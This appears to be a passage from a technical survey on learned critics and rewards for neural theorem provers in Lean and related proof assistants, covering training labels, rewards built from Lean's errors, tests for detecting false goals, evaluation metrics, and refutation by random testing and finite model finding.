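Lample and colleagues used softer labels in HyperTree Proof Search. A solved goal gets 1 and an "invalid" goal, where every sampled tactic led nowhere, gets 0. A goal that is neither, but that the search visited often enough, gets the search's own estimate of its value. They compared this with a "hard" critic, trained with 0 for every goal that the search had not solved, which is close to Gauthier's labelling. On Equations, a test environment of mathematical identities that they built themselves, the results were:

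| Critic | Identities proved during training |
|---|---|
| Soft labels | 78.1% |
| No critic | 65.6% |
| Hard labels | 63.1% |

Treating every unproved goal as hopeless was thus slightly worse than having no critic. The hard critic did much better on theorems from Metamath, a proof system whose only rule is substitution. It scored 57.4% on the test set, the same as the soft critic, compared with 52.2% with no critic. The harm done by the mixed label evidently depends on how many of the unproved goals were within the prover's reach.

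The soft label has a weakness of its own with false goals, because the search's estimate is built partly from the critic's scores. Suppose the critic scores ⊢ Q at 0.8. The search assumes "not Q" and gets a new goal, which the critic also scores at 0.8. The average value recorded for ⊢ Q stays near 0.8 and becomes its next training label. The label drops only when the search finds the branches below ⊢ Q invalid or the critic scores them lower. This loop may keep false goals overrated in practice, but that is a hypothesis, since Lample and colleagues did not track false goals separately.

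### Preferences between steps and between attempts

Yes-or-no labels go wrong when they mark a sound step as bad. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CARTS*, call such examples false negatives. They trace them to the habit of labelling every tactic off the known proof as negative, because checking whether such a tactic could also have worked is hard. Their remedy is to train on comparisons. At a state s, the tactic from the known proof should score higher than another tactic that the prover proposed there. If V is the critic's score, the model gives the preference the probability

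exp V(s, good) / (exp V(s, good) + exp V(s, other)),

and training raises this probability. When the other tactic was in fact sound, the comparison does less damage than a flat label of 0, since it requires only that the known step score higher.

The comparison correctly ranks `right` above `left` for the toy theorem, but the formula uses only the difference between the two scores. A critic that scores `right` at 0.9 and `left` at 0.7 fits this example exactly as well as one that scores them at 0.3 and 0.1, since both give the preference a probability of about 0.55. This does no harm when a search is choosing between the two tactics. It can be a problem when the score is used as a reward, because the policy receives the score itself, and the comparison does not push the score of a losing step towards zero.

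Yang and colleagues also filter the data to remove sound steps that the labelling would wrongly mark as bad. They turn each resulting state into a vector with a general-purpose text encoder and drop a negative example if its vector is too close to that of the correct next state. The filter could also remove the most instructive false goals, because ⊢ Q and ⊢ R differ by only one character, as do many true inequalities and their false variants. How often this happens depends on the encoder and the threshold, and the results don't measure it separately.

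During a search, the final score is the average of the network's output and α, the share of sampled tactics that Lean accepted at the current state. The score includes α because a state where most tactics fail is probably too hard for the prover. But Lean accepts tactics without checking whether the resulting goals are true. With α = 0.8, a step that the network scores at 0.1 still gets a final score of 0.45.

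On its own, this value function helped modestly. Yang and colleagues tested it with three provers on the 244 problems of the MiniF2F test set. With it, one prover solved about one more problem than with ordinary tree search, another solved about three more, and the strongest solved about one fewer.

*Compile to Compress* (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026) applies preferences to whole proofs. Its prover writes a complete proof, reads Lean's error messages, and tries to repair it. The critic scores each failed attempt together with its messages, and the score determines whether the prover repairs that attempt or starts afresh. If a chain of repairs ends in an accepted proof, the preferences rank each attempt in the chain above the earlier ones, and all of them above starting afresh. They rank any other attempt below starting afresh.

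An attempt at the theorem about squares might contain the false lemma y > x². Training ranks the attempt above a fresh start if a later repair replaces the lemma and completes the proof, and below one if no repair succeeds within the budget. The lemma is false in both cases, so the label is a poor guide to whether the attempt's goals are true. It records whether this prover managed to repair the attempt, which is what Li, Tian and Wang need for their search.

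Lean's error messages don't reliably show whether a goal is false either. `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, fails on y > x² because the statement is false, and on y² > x², which is true, because the proof needs multiplication. Both failures produce the message that `linarith` found no contradiction. On the hardest MiniF2F problems, this message made up about 20% of the errors from the stronger of the two provers that Li and colleagues trained, and the prover repaired only 0.07% of them. Some of those errors presumably came from attempts to prove false statements, but the error counts don't show how many.

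For the same prover, choosing attempts with the critic instead of at random raised the share of MiniF2F problems solved from 84.43% to 86.89%. On PutnamBench, a set of 660 university competition problems, both methods solved 63 problems with 64 attempts per problem. With 256 attempts, using the critic raised the total from 104 to 110.

### Predicted success of an automatic prover

A critic can also predict whether a particular tool will prove a goal. *Planning to Hammer* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes Quarry, a system for Rocq in which a language model plans a proof by splitting the theorem into sublemmas. Quarry first checks each plan by having Rocq assume the sublemmas and confirm that the theorem follows. A plan with a false sublemma can pass this check. CoqHammer, which passes goals to external automatic provers, then tries to prove each sublemma.

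The critic then has to choose among the surviving plans. It is a linear formula over 28 features of each sublemma, such as the length of the conclusion, the number of hypotheses, and the number of comparison signs. All of them are counts, lengths or yes-or-no checks for certain symbols. Consider these two goals:

x < y ⊢ x ≤ y

x < y ⊢ y ≤ x

The first is true and the second is false, but all 28 features are the same for both. The formula therefore gives them the same score, whatever weights it learns from training data.

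The learned weights also favour some losing steps. Zhang and colleagues report that larger conclusions and longer lists of hypotheses strongly raise the predicted difficulty. Removing x > 0 from the theorem about squares makes the goal false but also shortens the list of hypotheses, which pushes the prediction towards "easy". Measurements therefore show that this critic rates shorter goals as easier, but it is still a guess that the neural critics above do the same. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that "easier" means easier for CoqHammer, and that a sublemma claiming more than the plan needs can still score well.

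Quarry's labels are better than its features. When collecting training data, it can keep trying the remaining plans for a goal after one succeeds, so a plan isn't labeled a failure just because another finished first. A plan with a false sublemma always fails, but sound plans that are too hard for CoqHammer fail too, and the labels don't distinguish between them.

By default, Quarry commits to one plan at each goal and gives up on the goal if that plan fails, so it can't prove a goal whose top-ranked plan contains a false sublemma. Even so, the share of theorems it proved was 7 to 13 percentage points higher than the strongest competitor's on three benchmarks. A critic can evidently be very useful for planning even when it can't distinguish a true inequality from its reverse.

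### Combining the scores of several goals

A tactic often leaves several goals, and the prover has to combine their values into one number. Lample and colleagues multiply the values, assuming "for simplicity" that the chances of solving the goals are independent. One advantage of multiplying is that if the critic scores a single false goal at 0, the product is 0 however high the other goals score.

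Multiplying the goals' scores fails when the critic misses the false goal, and also when no single goal is false on its own. The earlier transitivity step leaves n < ?m and ?m < n + 1, which no whole number ?m satisfies together. Scores of 0.9 and 0.95 would be reasonable for the two goals separately, but their product is 0.855, while the true value for the pair is 0.

The combined score is wrong because the proof needs a single ?m that satisfies both inequalities, while each score only estimates whether some ?m satisfies one of them. Dropping the assumption of independence would barely help, because if two events have probabilities 0.9 and 0.95, the chance that both happen is at least 0.9 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85, however they depend on each other. Gauthier, who multiplies values in a similar way, describes the result as a lower bound on provability, but it can be far too high for goals that share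 a metavariable.

Other simple rules are no safer. The table shows the results of three of them on the transitivity step, a false lemma that the critic correctly scores low, and a harmless split into five true goals. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Goals and scores | Product | Average | Lowest | Provable together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n < ?m (0.9), ?m < n + 1 (0.95) | 0.855 | 0.925 | 0.9 | No |
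| False lemma (0.2), easy main goal (0.99) | 0.198 | 0.595 | 0.2 | No |
| Five true goals (0.9 each) | 0.590 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |

Averaging the goals' scores hides the false lemma. Multiplying them reveals it but undervalues the five true goals, so a `left` that leaves one false goal scored at 0.8 would score higher than a sound split into five. Taking the lowest score works well in both cases but still misses the transitivity step. Counting closed goals is worse than any of these because it rewards choosing ?m = n + 1, which closes the first inequality and leaves the false goal n + 1 < n + 1.

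HyperTree Proof Search avoids the transitivity error by keeping goals that share a metavariable together, so that the critic scores them as one state. The search also works on all the goals of a tactic at once. Lample and colleagues point out that concentrating on the goal that looks hardest, as is the practice in two-player games, could neglect a goal that looks easy but is impossible, such as a false lemma with a high score.

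### Rewards based on Lean's errors

Kim and Yun built a dense reward from Lean's error messages that needs no learned critic. It gives each tactic in a successful proof a reward of 1. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error gets −0.05, and each tactic from the first error onward gets −0.1. They then subtract the average success rate on the theorem from each of these values, which leaves the differences between them unchanged.

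They justify the scheme with an idealised value function. Let V(s) be the chance that an attempt now at state s ends in a proof, and q(s) the chance that the next tactic raises no error. They argue that after a tactic without an error the value becomes

V(s′) = V(s) / q(s).

Since q(s) is at most 1, the value can only rise until the first error, when it drops to 0. They offer this as an interpretation of the reward and don't claim a guarantee of optimality.

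A losing step breaks the pattern. Suppose that at ⊢ Q ∨ R the policy picks `left` 60% of the time, picks `right` 30%, and makes an error in the remaining 10%, and that it finishes the proof in 90% of the attempts that pick `right`. Then V is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and q is 0.9, so the formula predicts a value of 0.3 after any tactic without an error. The actual value is 0.9 after `right` and 0 after `left`, which average to 0.3 when weighted by how often the policy picks each. So the value rises on average along a prefix without errors, but a particular step can reduce it to 0 without raising an error.

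The error comes later, when some tactic fails on ⊢ Q or the proof ends with the goal still open. That failure gets −0.1, and `left` gets the milder −0.05. Kim and Yun describe a related failure on a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad. Their model substituted nine pairs of numbers into an equation about an unknown function and then called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic that can't handle such a goal. `omega` received the error penalty, although the plan had gone wrong earlier. The general equation was still among the hypotheses, so the goal was probably stuck rather than false, but the reward is the same in both cases.

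The scheme has one protection against losing steps. An accepted proof can't contain a losing step unless a command in the proof undoes it, so `left` never gets the reward of 1. If the policy finishes the proof in even a tenth of the attempts that pick `right`, the average reward for `right` is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.05) = 0.055, compared with −0.05 for `left`, which ranks the two tactics correctly. If every attempt fails, both tactics average −0.05, and the reward doesn't favor the sound one.

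### What failed searches could teach

None of this proves that learned critics must overrate false goals. There is a good argument that a critic trained on enough failed searches would learn to recognise many of them. Because the kernel rejects proofs of false goals, no search ever gives one the label "proved". True goals receive that label some of the time, and more often as the prover improves. For goals that look alike to the critic, the ideal score is therefore

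chance that such a goal is true × chance that the prover proves it if true.

If goals of some kind are nearly always false, the first factor is close to 0, and so is the ideal score. For example, a conclusion that mentions a variable found in none of the hypotheses should often be a sign that the goal is false, and a network could learn this pattern without representing counterexamples.

Searches that keep retraining the critic can also correct its mistakes. When HyperTree Proof Search overrates a false goal, it visits the goal often, and frequently visited goals enter the training data. If the branches below the goal keep failing, its label falls. LeanProgress can't correct itself this way because false goals never enter its data, however often the search visits them. In Lample and colleagues' experiments, the soft critic produced a gain of 12.5 percentage points on Equations and about 5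 on Metamath, which shows that labels from searches carry useful information. Part of that gain may come from avoiding false goals, but it could equally come from avoiding true goals that would have taken too long, and the experiments can't separate the two.

The argument has a limit, because the formula can give the same score to a goal that is probably false and a true goal that is hard to prove. A goal with a 5% chance of being true, which the prover would certainly prove if it were true, has an ideal score of 0.05. So does a goal that is certainly true but that the prover proves one time in twenty. A reward based on even a perfect critic of this kind would therefore discourage attempts at hard true goals as strongly as attempts at goals that are probably false.

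The argument is weakest for false goals that closely resemble true ones. Under the hypotheses x > 0 and y > x, the statement y² > xy is true and y > x² is false, and a general impression of how such inequalities look will not reliably separate them. Training a policy on the critic's score would also reward it for reaching false goals that the critic overrates, so these could become more common in training than they were in the searches that produced the labels.

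## Testing whether a critic can detect falsity

No critic can score every goal correctly. The reason is the halting problem: as Alan Turing's work of 1936 showed, no program can decide for every other program whether it eventually stops. A proof assistant can state such a question as an ordinary goal about a program p:

⊢ for every n, p is still running after n steps

A proof goal can have the form "for every n, program p has not stopped by step n." This goal is false if p ever stops, and any step number by which p has stopped is a counterexample. No critic can give every false goal of this form a low score and every true one a high score, because a critic always finishes computing its score, so it would decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

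The theorem rules out a critic that is always right about both true and false goals. A critic that scores every goal 0 detects all the false ones, but it also rejects all the true ones. The theorem doesn't limit how rare the errors can be, and they might all occur on goals that no prover ever encounters. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* makes this argument in detail. Real provers work mostly on library theorems, benchmark problems and recurring proof patterns, so a critic can be accurate on the states that occur in practice even if it is useless elsewhere.

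The same paper bounds the effect of a critic's errors. If every score in the region the prover visits is within ε of its ideal value, always taking the highest-scoring step lowers the chance of a proof by at most 2ε times the average number of steps per attempt. With ε = 0.01 and ten steps, the loss is at most 0.2. But ε is the largest error in the region, so a single false goal scored at 0.8 makes ε at least 0.8. The bound then exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The average error would be much smaller, but the theorem does not apply to it.

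For some goals there is no such limit. The theorem about P, Q and R uses only "and", "or" and "not", and a program can decide any goal of that kind by trying every combination of true and false. Networks can learn part of this skill. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained a network only to predict whether some combination makes a formula true. A goal of this kind is false when some combination makes its hypotheses true and its conclusion false, so this amounts to predicting falsity. The network was trained on random problems and also solved some that encoded graph colouring and other tasks, though it was much weaker than ordinary solvers. Its labels recorded whether each formula could be made true, whereas a prover's critic usually learns from what a search managed to prove.

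### What VERITAS measured

*VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao et al., 2026) compares a critic's estimates with what happened afterwards. VERITAS is a Lean prover built from general-purpose language models with no further training. The paper tests it on the 244 theorems of the MiniF2F test set, once with Claude Haiku 5.5 and once with GPT-6 Luna. The prover first samples five complete proofs of each theorem. If Lean rejects all five, the prover tries to repair them with standard tactics, keeps the beginnings that Lean accepted, and prepares to search from those.

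Before that search starts, the critic reads the statement, the failed attempts and Lean's messages. It is the same language model with a different prompt, and it answers two questions: whether the theorem is false as stated, and how likely the prover is to solve it with its remaining attempts. Theorems rated below 0.1 get two rounds of search instead of ten. The estimates and outcomes were:

| Critic's estimate | Solved with Claude Haiku 5.5 | Solved with GPT-6 Luna |
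|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 2 of 23 | 1 of 29 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 5 of 11 | 7 of 14 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 9 of 11 | 14 of 17 |
| 0.6 or more | 11 of 13 | 14 of 18 |

The critic is clearly good at predicting which theorems this prover will solve. Its scores are less accurate as probabilities, since the prover solved 82% of the theorems rated between 0.3 and 0.6.

Part of the pattern could be self-fulfilling, because the low-rated theorems got less search. Acharya and colleagues checked this against three other proving methods, which spent their full budget on the same theorems and solved at most two of them, so most of the low-rated theorems were hard for every method tried. Without the critic, the search cost 41% more with Haiku and solved one more theorem, while with Luna it cost 26% more and solved five more. The critic may have given low ratings to some of those extra theorems.

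These results concern difficulty. There is much less evidence about falsity. The critic marked 9 theorems as false with Haiku and 12 with Luna. The prover then proved one of them, so that verdict was wrong. The other 20 have neither a proof nor a reported counterexample. Some of those 20 verdicts are probably correct, since several MiniF2F statements are known to be false or trivial as written in Lean. But the results are compatible with any number of correct verdicts from 0 to 20, and they don't show how many false theorems the critic failed to mark.

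The low estimates can't show whether the critic detects falsity. Even if all nine of Haiku's verdicts were right and all nine theorems had estimates below 0.1, the lowest band would still contain 12 unsolved theorems that the critic did not label false and that may simply be hard.

VERITAS also uses its critic to score goals that come up during the search, which is closer to what a dense reward requires. It prompts the critic to give a score of 0 if the remaining goal is false, and a low score if the goal is no simpler than the original theorem. The search discards states scored below 0.05. The first instruction is appropriate, but the second could favour losing steps, since ⊢ Q is simpler than ⊢ Q ∨ R even when only ⊢ Q ∨ R is provable. The experiments measure only how these scores affect the search as a whole, so they don't show how often the critic gave a false goal a low score.

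### Language models as judges of formal statements

No published work appears to test a learned critic on proof goals that are certified to be false. Several papers come close, but each measures something slightly different.

*FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell correct Lean proofs from incorrect ones, using 250 pairs that each contain a correct and a faulty proof of the same MiniF2F theorem. Claude Opus 4.5, which had also helped to produce the faulty proofs, did best. When it rated the proofs separately, it scored the correct one higher in 70.1% of pairs. When it saw both proofs together, it chose the correct one in both orders in 59.8% of pairs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B scored only 13.7% and 9.4% on these tests, so training a model to write Lean proofs evidently doesn't ensure that it can judge them. But a faulty proof may cite the wrong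 hypothesis while every goal along the way is true, so a model could do well on this benchmark and still overrate ⊢ Q.

Other judges assess statements instead of proofs. *ProofPatch* (2026) asks a language model whether a Lean statement is faithful to the textbook problem it came from, and its answers match the labels 84.5% of the time. But two of the statements labelled faithful are false at n = 0, a case that a reference version of the same exercise excludes, so a judge that matched every label would have approved both.

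*MathlibLemma* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest figure to an error rate for detecting falsity. A language model proposes missing lemmas for Lean's mathematical library, and a second language-model call acts as a judge, discarding those it considers mathematically wrong. After a further stage that repairs the Lean code, 4,028 non-trivial statements remained. Several provers together proved 37% of them. In an audited sample of the rest, 78% were mathematically sound. If the sample is representative, about 0.63 × 0.22, or 14%, of the 4,028 statements were unsound. Some may have become unsound during the repair, after the judge had accepted them. The figure also doesn't measure how many true lemmas the judge rejected.

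ByteDance's prover already uses such verdicts in training. In *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), one model splits a theorem into lemmas and another judges whether each lemma is true. A single "incorrect" verdict is enough to reject the whole split. The judge is told to look for counterexamples and not to assume that the other lemmas are true. It also receives a list of the places where Lean departs from ordinary mathematics. Over the natural numbers, for example, (n − 1) + 1 = n is false in Lean at n = 0, because 0 − 1 is defined as 0. The finished system solved 88% of the problems in PutnamBench, but this figure doesn't measure the judge's accuracy, because it also depends on the prover, the planner and a large amount of search.

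### Building a test from finished proofs

A direct test needs goals whose truth or falsity is certain, and finished proofs can supply them. The tester takes a state from such a proof, applies a step that loses provability from one of the families described earlier, and keeps the result if Lean accepts the step and a refuter finds a counterexample. Lean should then check the counterexample, because ordinary arithmetic would miss cases like 0 − 1 = 0, which holds for Lean's natural numbers.

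If the refuter finds nothing, the tester should leave the goal out and not label it true. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and label a goal false without proof. *Maestro* (2026), a system in which several agents develop formal proofs together, accepts a claim of falsity only with a compiled proof of the exact negation or a compiled countermodel. Under its instructions, the lack of such a certificate is not evidence of falsity.

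Each false goal then needs a true sibling, a similar goal with a proof that Lean has accepted. The best siblings come from the same state and the same kind of step as the false goal. In the second row below, the hypothesis y > 0 is redundant in the starting state, so removing it gives a true sibling for the false goal produced by removing x > 0.

| Step | False goal | Counterexample | True sibling |
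|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | x > 0, y > x ⊢ y > x² | x = 2, y = 3 | x > 0, y > x ⊢ y² > y |
| Removing a hypothesis | y > 0, y > x ⊢ y² > x² | x = −2, y = 1 | x > 0, y > x ⊢ y² > x² |
| Witness for "there is" | x > 0, y > x ⊢ x < 2x and 2x ≤ y | x = 2, y = 3 | x > 0, y > x ⊢ x < x + 1 and x + 1 ≤ y |

The true and false goals in the test need to be similar in length because losing steps often shorten a goal. If the false goals were usually shorter, a critic could appear to detect falsity just by preferring long goals, and if they were usually longer, a preference for short goals would have the same effect.

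Features other than length may also give away which goals are false. *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?* (2018) addresses this by swapping the conclusions of two true entailments to make two false ones. For instance, x < y ⊢ x ≤ y and y < x ⊢ y ≤ x are both true, but become false when their conclusions are swapped. Across the four goals, each hypothesis and each conclusion occurs once in a true goal and once in a false one, so a critic that looks at only one side of ⊢ can do no better than guess. Few proof states will allow such a clean swap, but a tester can include some groups built this way as a control.

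The false goals should also be plausible. For *BrokenMath* (2025), a benchmark of false theorems in ordinary mathematical language, an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist discarded theorems that were meaningless or too easy to spot as false. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) keeps a false variant of a theorem only if it is definitely false given the original and a reader who didn't know the original might believe it. For a training reward, the prover's own plausible mistakes are more relevant, so at least part of the test should use losing steps that the prover policy itself proposed. Benchmark errors can supply more false goals. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found 398 machine-certified defects in Lean benchmarks, including some statements with counterexamples. Other defects include theorems with contradictory hypotheses, which are vacuously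 true and so don't belong among the false goals.

The third class is stuck goals. To collect them, the tester runs the prover on states from long library proofs, using the same budget as in training, and keeps the goals it fails to prove. The library proofs guarantee that these goals are true. Without this class, a critic that recognises only difficulty could pass the test, since false goals are impossible to prove and their true siblings are often easy. VERITAS's critic might separate false goals from easy ones very well, but its results don't show how well it would separate false goals from stuck ones.

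If the critic will train on refuted goals, the tester should hold out whole families of losing steps from its training data. Suppose it trains on false goals from `exfalso` and transitivity. Testing it on new transitivity goals would show whether it learned about transitivity, but it would take a test on bad witnesses and dropped hypotheses to show whether it learned anything more general. Training and test goals should also come from different theorems, or the critic could recognise the theorem. If the critic reads the earlier tactics, the tester should also run it without them, because the word `exfalso` may be a better clue than the goal.

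A test should report results separately for each family, because an average can hide large differences between them. In FormalRewardBench, most of the judge model CompassJudger-14B's overall score reflects an ability to tell Python from Lean. The model picked the correct proof every time when the faulty version was written in Python instead of Lean, but only 2% of the time when the faulty version was a long, elaborate Lean proof.

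Even a careful test is biased toward false goals that are easy to refute, because it includes only those that some refuter managed to refute. Most of these will have small counterexamples, but a critic is most useful for false goals that a quick refuter can't refute. The tester can reduce this bias by giving the refuter far more time than training would allow and by reporting results separately for the goals that needed the extra time.

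### Pair accuracy, AUROC and false goals among high scores

Accuracy within pairs is the share of pairs in which the true sibling scores higher, with a tie counting as half. If the critic predicts steps remaining, fewer steps count as a higher score. Guessing gives 50% on average. With 100 pairs, a critic that scores at random will get between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so small tests can't detect small differences in accuracy. The rule for ties can greatly change the result. Ulusan and colleagues count a tie between separately rated proofs as an error, which may be why many models scored far below 50%.

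AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a true goal chosen at random from the whole test scores higher than a false one chosen the same way, again with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The tester should compute it once for false goals against the easy true ones and once for false goals against the stuck ones. A critic with 0.9 on the first and 0.5 on the second is measuring difficulty rather than falsity.

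The same calculation can be applied to VERITAS, with "solved" in place of "true" and "unsolved" in place of "false". Computed from only the four bands in the table, the AUROC is 0.86 for both models. This is a strong result for predicting success, but someone might mistake it for evidence that a critic detects falsity. Gauthier's 84.7% accuracy on unproved goals could be misread in the same way.

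For a training reward, the most important measure is the share of high-scoring goals that are false. In an invented example with 800 true goals and 200 false ones, the critic scores 300 of the true goals and 40 of the false ones above 0.8. If every goal scoring above 0.8 earns the reward, 340 goals earn it, and 40 of those (11.8%) are false.

That is better than the 20% among all states, so the critic has learned something. But an error rate low enough for search may still be too high for a training reward.

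In practice, some states will be unresolved. If the tester had proofs for only 240 of the 300 true states with high scores, they would not know whether the other 60 were true. The share of high-scoring states that are false could then be anywhere from 40/340, or 11.8%, to 100/340, or 29.4%. Leaving those 60 out would give a single figure of 40/280, or 14.3%, but this assumes that the unresolved states are false as often as the resolved ones.

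### Why high scores matter more than average accuracy

Two critics with the same pair accuracy can affect training very differently. Suppose each scores the true goal above the false one in 80% of pairs. When the first critic gets a pair wrong, it typically gives the false goal 0.3 and the true one 0.2, while the second gives them 0.9 and 0.8. The first critic still favours the wrong step when those are the only two options, but the policy can usually get a higher reward elsewhere. The second gives a false goal nearly its highest reward, so training encourages the policy to return to that goal.

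A policy that selects high-scoring states also runs into the critic's errors more often than random sampling would. In the invented example, the critic scores 40 of 200 false goals above 0.8, so any one false goal has a 20% chance of a high score. If a state offers five steps that lead to false goals and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of those goals gets a high score is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and the policy needs to find only one. A larger choice of tactics therefore makes the problem worse even when the critic stays the same.

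For the same reason, the tester should report the share of false states at several score thresholds, including the level that the policy reaches late in training. Suppose 50 of the 340 promising states score above 0.95 and 30 of those 50 are false. Among states scoring above 0.8, the false share is still 11.8%, but among those above 0.95 it is 60%. Pair accuracy may barely reflect this, because it gives those 30 states no more weight than any other 30. A policy trained on the score would learn mostly from those 30 false states.

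The mix of states changes too. Suppose training on the score raises the proportion of false states from 20% to 60%, while the critic still scores 20% of false states and 37.5% of true ones above 0.8. Out of 1,000 states, 120 false and 150 true ones now score above 0.8, so the false share of these high-scoring states has risen from 11.8% to 44.4%. AUROC wouldn't change if the distribution of scores within each class stayed the same, because it doesn't depend on how common false states are.

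These figures may well change during training, because the policy learns to reach the particular false goals that the critic overrates, which also raises the 20%. The bound in *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* covers only the region of states on which the critic was trained, so it no longer holds when a new prover leaves that region. A test on states from library proofs therefore measures the critic as it is before training starts. To find out what is being rewarded later, the tester has to collect new states from the trained policy, run the refuter on those with high scores, and recompute the share.

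## Refuting goals with random testing, model finders and decision procedures

Guessing values for a goal's variables and evaluating it is the least computationally demanding way to refute it. Other tools search for values more systematically, and some can also prove that no counterexample exists. The outcome is a counterexample, a proof that the goal is true, or neither. An inconclusive result is easy to misread because, depending on the tool, it appears as an error, a warning, a "possible counterexample" or even a success.

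### Random testing

QuickCheck, a library that Koen Claessen and John Hughes released for Haskell in 2000, made random testing popular among programmers. The programmer writes down a property that should hold for every input, and QuickCheck evaluates it on random inputs. Plausible does the same for Lean goals, and its documentation page, *Testable Class*, describes it as a port of QuickCheck.

Take the goal y > x ⊢ y² > x², which is what remains of the theorem about squares when a prover drops x > 0. Plausible handles it in five steps:

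1. It turns the goal into a closed statement: for all x and y, if y > x then y² > x².
2. It looks for a way to generate random integers and for programs that evaluate y > x and y² > x². If it finds none, it can't test the goal.
3. It draws a pair of values, starting with small ones. If y > x is false for that pair, it discards the pair and draws again.
4. If y > x is true, it evaluates y² > x². If this is false, the pair is a counterexample, and Plausible looks for smaller values that also work. It might reduce x = −57, y = 12 to x = −1, y = 0.
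5. If 100 pairs satisfy both the hypothesis and the conclusion, it stops and reports success.

When Plausible finds a counterexample, its result contains a Lean proof that the statement is false, so nobody needs to recheck it. A success occasionally comes with a proof that the goal is true, but usually it means only that the samples passed. The third possible result, "gave up", means that Plausible failed to generate suitable values.

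The tactic version of Plausible is risky in a training pipeline. Plausible's documentation says that after 100 tests pass, the tactic behaves like `admit`, which closes a goal without proving it. Lean flags the finished theorem as incomplete, but a reward that counted closed goals would count this one. The documentation also says that giving up raises an error, just as a counterexample does, but the examples in lean-ja's *plausible*, a page of a Japanese guide to Lean, show only a warning. A pipeline should therefore read the result itself rather than rely on whether the tactic raised an error.

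### Samples needed to find a counterexample

If a fraction p of random samples refute a goal, the chance that n independent samples include a counterexample is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each random sample has a probability p = 1% of being a counterexample, 100 independent samples will include one 63% of the time. At p = 0.1%, that falls to 9.5%. A 95% chance of finding a counterexample takes 299 samples in the first case and 2,995 in the second, or roughly 3/p.

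These rates determine how much passing a test lowers the probability that a goal is false. Suppose 20% of the goals that reach the tester are false. Of the goals that survive 100 samples, 8.4% are false if p = 1% for every false goal, and 18.4% are false if p = 0.1%.

Many losing steps leave goals that are much easier to refute than this one. The table shows how many of the 441 pairs of integers from −10 to 10 are counterexamples. The tester is assumed to draw each pair with equal probability.

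| Goal | Pairs that satisfy the hypotheses | Counterexamples | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| y > x ⊢ y² > x² | 210 | 110 | 11 |
| x > 0, y > x ⊢ False | 45 | 45 | 28 |
| x > 0, y > x ⊢ y > x² | 45 | 29 | 45 |
| x > 0, y > x ⊢ x < 2x and 2x ≤ y | 45 | 20 | 65 |

The second goal is the one `exfalso` leaves. Every pair that satisfies its hypotheses refutes it, so the tester only has to find such a pair. The first goal drops a hypothesis from a true theorem, and *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that any counterexample to such a goal must violate the dropped hypothesis. Here that means x ≤ 0, and drawing x only from −10 to 0 raises the share of draws that refute the goal from 25% to 48%.

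Random testing does much worse when few values satisfy the hypotheses. Consider

x > 0, y > 0, y² = 2x² + 1 ⊢ x = 2

When x and y are integers from −20 to 20, only two of the 1,681 possible pairs satisfy the hypotheses. The pair x = 2, y = 3 also satisfies the conclusion, but x = 12, y = 17 does not, so it is a counterexample. One hundred random draws have a 5.8% chance of finding it, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 5,000 draws. Trying all 1,681 pairs in order would be certain to find it.

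Discarding samples that fail the hypotheses and drawing again has limited benefit, because the tester has to stop after some number of draws. Suppose 1% of draws satisfy the hypotheses, 1% of those refute the goal, and the tester makes at most ten draws for each of its 100 tests. On average, fewer than ten tests find a sample that satisfies the hypotheses, so the chance of finding a counterexample is about 9%. If all 100 tests found one, the chance would be about 63%.

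A generator that produces only values satisfying the hypotheses can avoid this waste. Plausible's documentation gives the example of a custom type made of two numbers x ≤ y. The type's generator draws x and a difference d, then returns x and x + d, so every sample satisfies the condition. The same method works for x > 0 and y > x if the generator draws two natural numbers a and b, then sets x = a + 1 and y = x + b + 1. With this generator, the first sample refutes the `exfalso` goal.

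### Tests whose hypotheses never held

An implication is automatically true when its hypothesis is false. A naive tester could therefore check "if y² = 2x² + 1, then x = 2" on 100 samples and report 100 passes, although every sample violates the hypothesis. These passes are vacuous because the conclusion was never tested in a case where the hypothesis holds. Plausible avoids this by counting a sample that violates the hypothesis as neither a success nor a failure (see the page on Plausible's generators).

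Plausible gives up when none of its samples satisfies the hypotheses, which leaves open whether the goal is true. The lean-ja guide shows this on the goal a ≠ a ⊢ a ≤ 1, which is true because no number satisfies the hypothesis. Plausible could also give up on a false goal whose hypotheses are merely hard to satisfy. Applying `exfalso` is sound in the first case and leads to a dead end in the second, but Plausible returns the same result for both.

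Plausible can report "gave up" even when some samples met the goal's hypotheses. In July 2025, Gareth Ma reported on the Lean community's chat forum that it gave up on a goal about numbers x and y with no common factor, although about 61% of random pairs meet that condition. The trace showed that Plausible had drawn several suitable pairs. Probably one test ran out of retries, which is enough to turn an otherwise successful run into "gave up". The earliest tests use the smallest values, and if x and y are both 0, their greatest common divisor is 0, not 1, so the pair doesn't meet the condition. Plausible has options for printing the accepted and discarded samples. A pipeline that logs how many samples met the hypotheses can distinguish a nearly complete run from a vacuous one.

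### Finite models

When a goal quantifies over whole functions or structures, even a single sample may be impossible to evaluate. Suppose a prover must show that an operation ∘ on some type is commutative, given only that ∘ is associative. To test a random operation on the integers, a program would have to check associativity for infinitely many triples.

A finite model finder gives the type a small number of elements instead. Nitpick, which Jasmin Blanchette and Tobias Nipkow introduced for Isabelle in 2010, tries sizes from 1 to 10 by default. A one-element type has only one operation, which is commutative. A type with two elements, a and b, has 16, including the one that always returns its left argument. That operation is associative, but a ∘ b = a while b ∘ a = b, so it refutes the goal.

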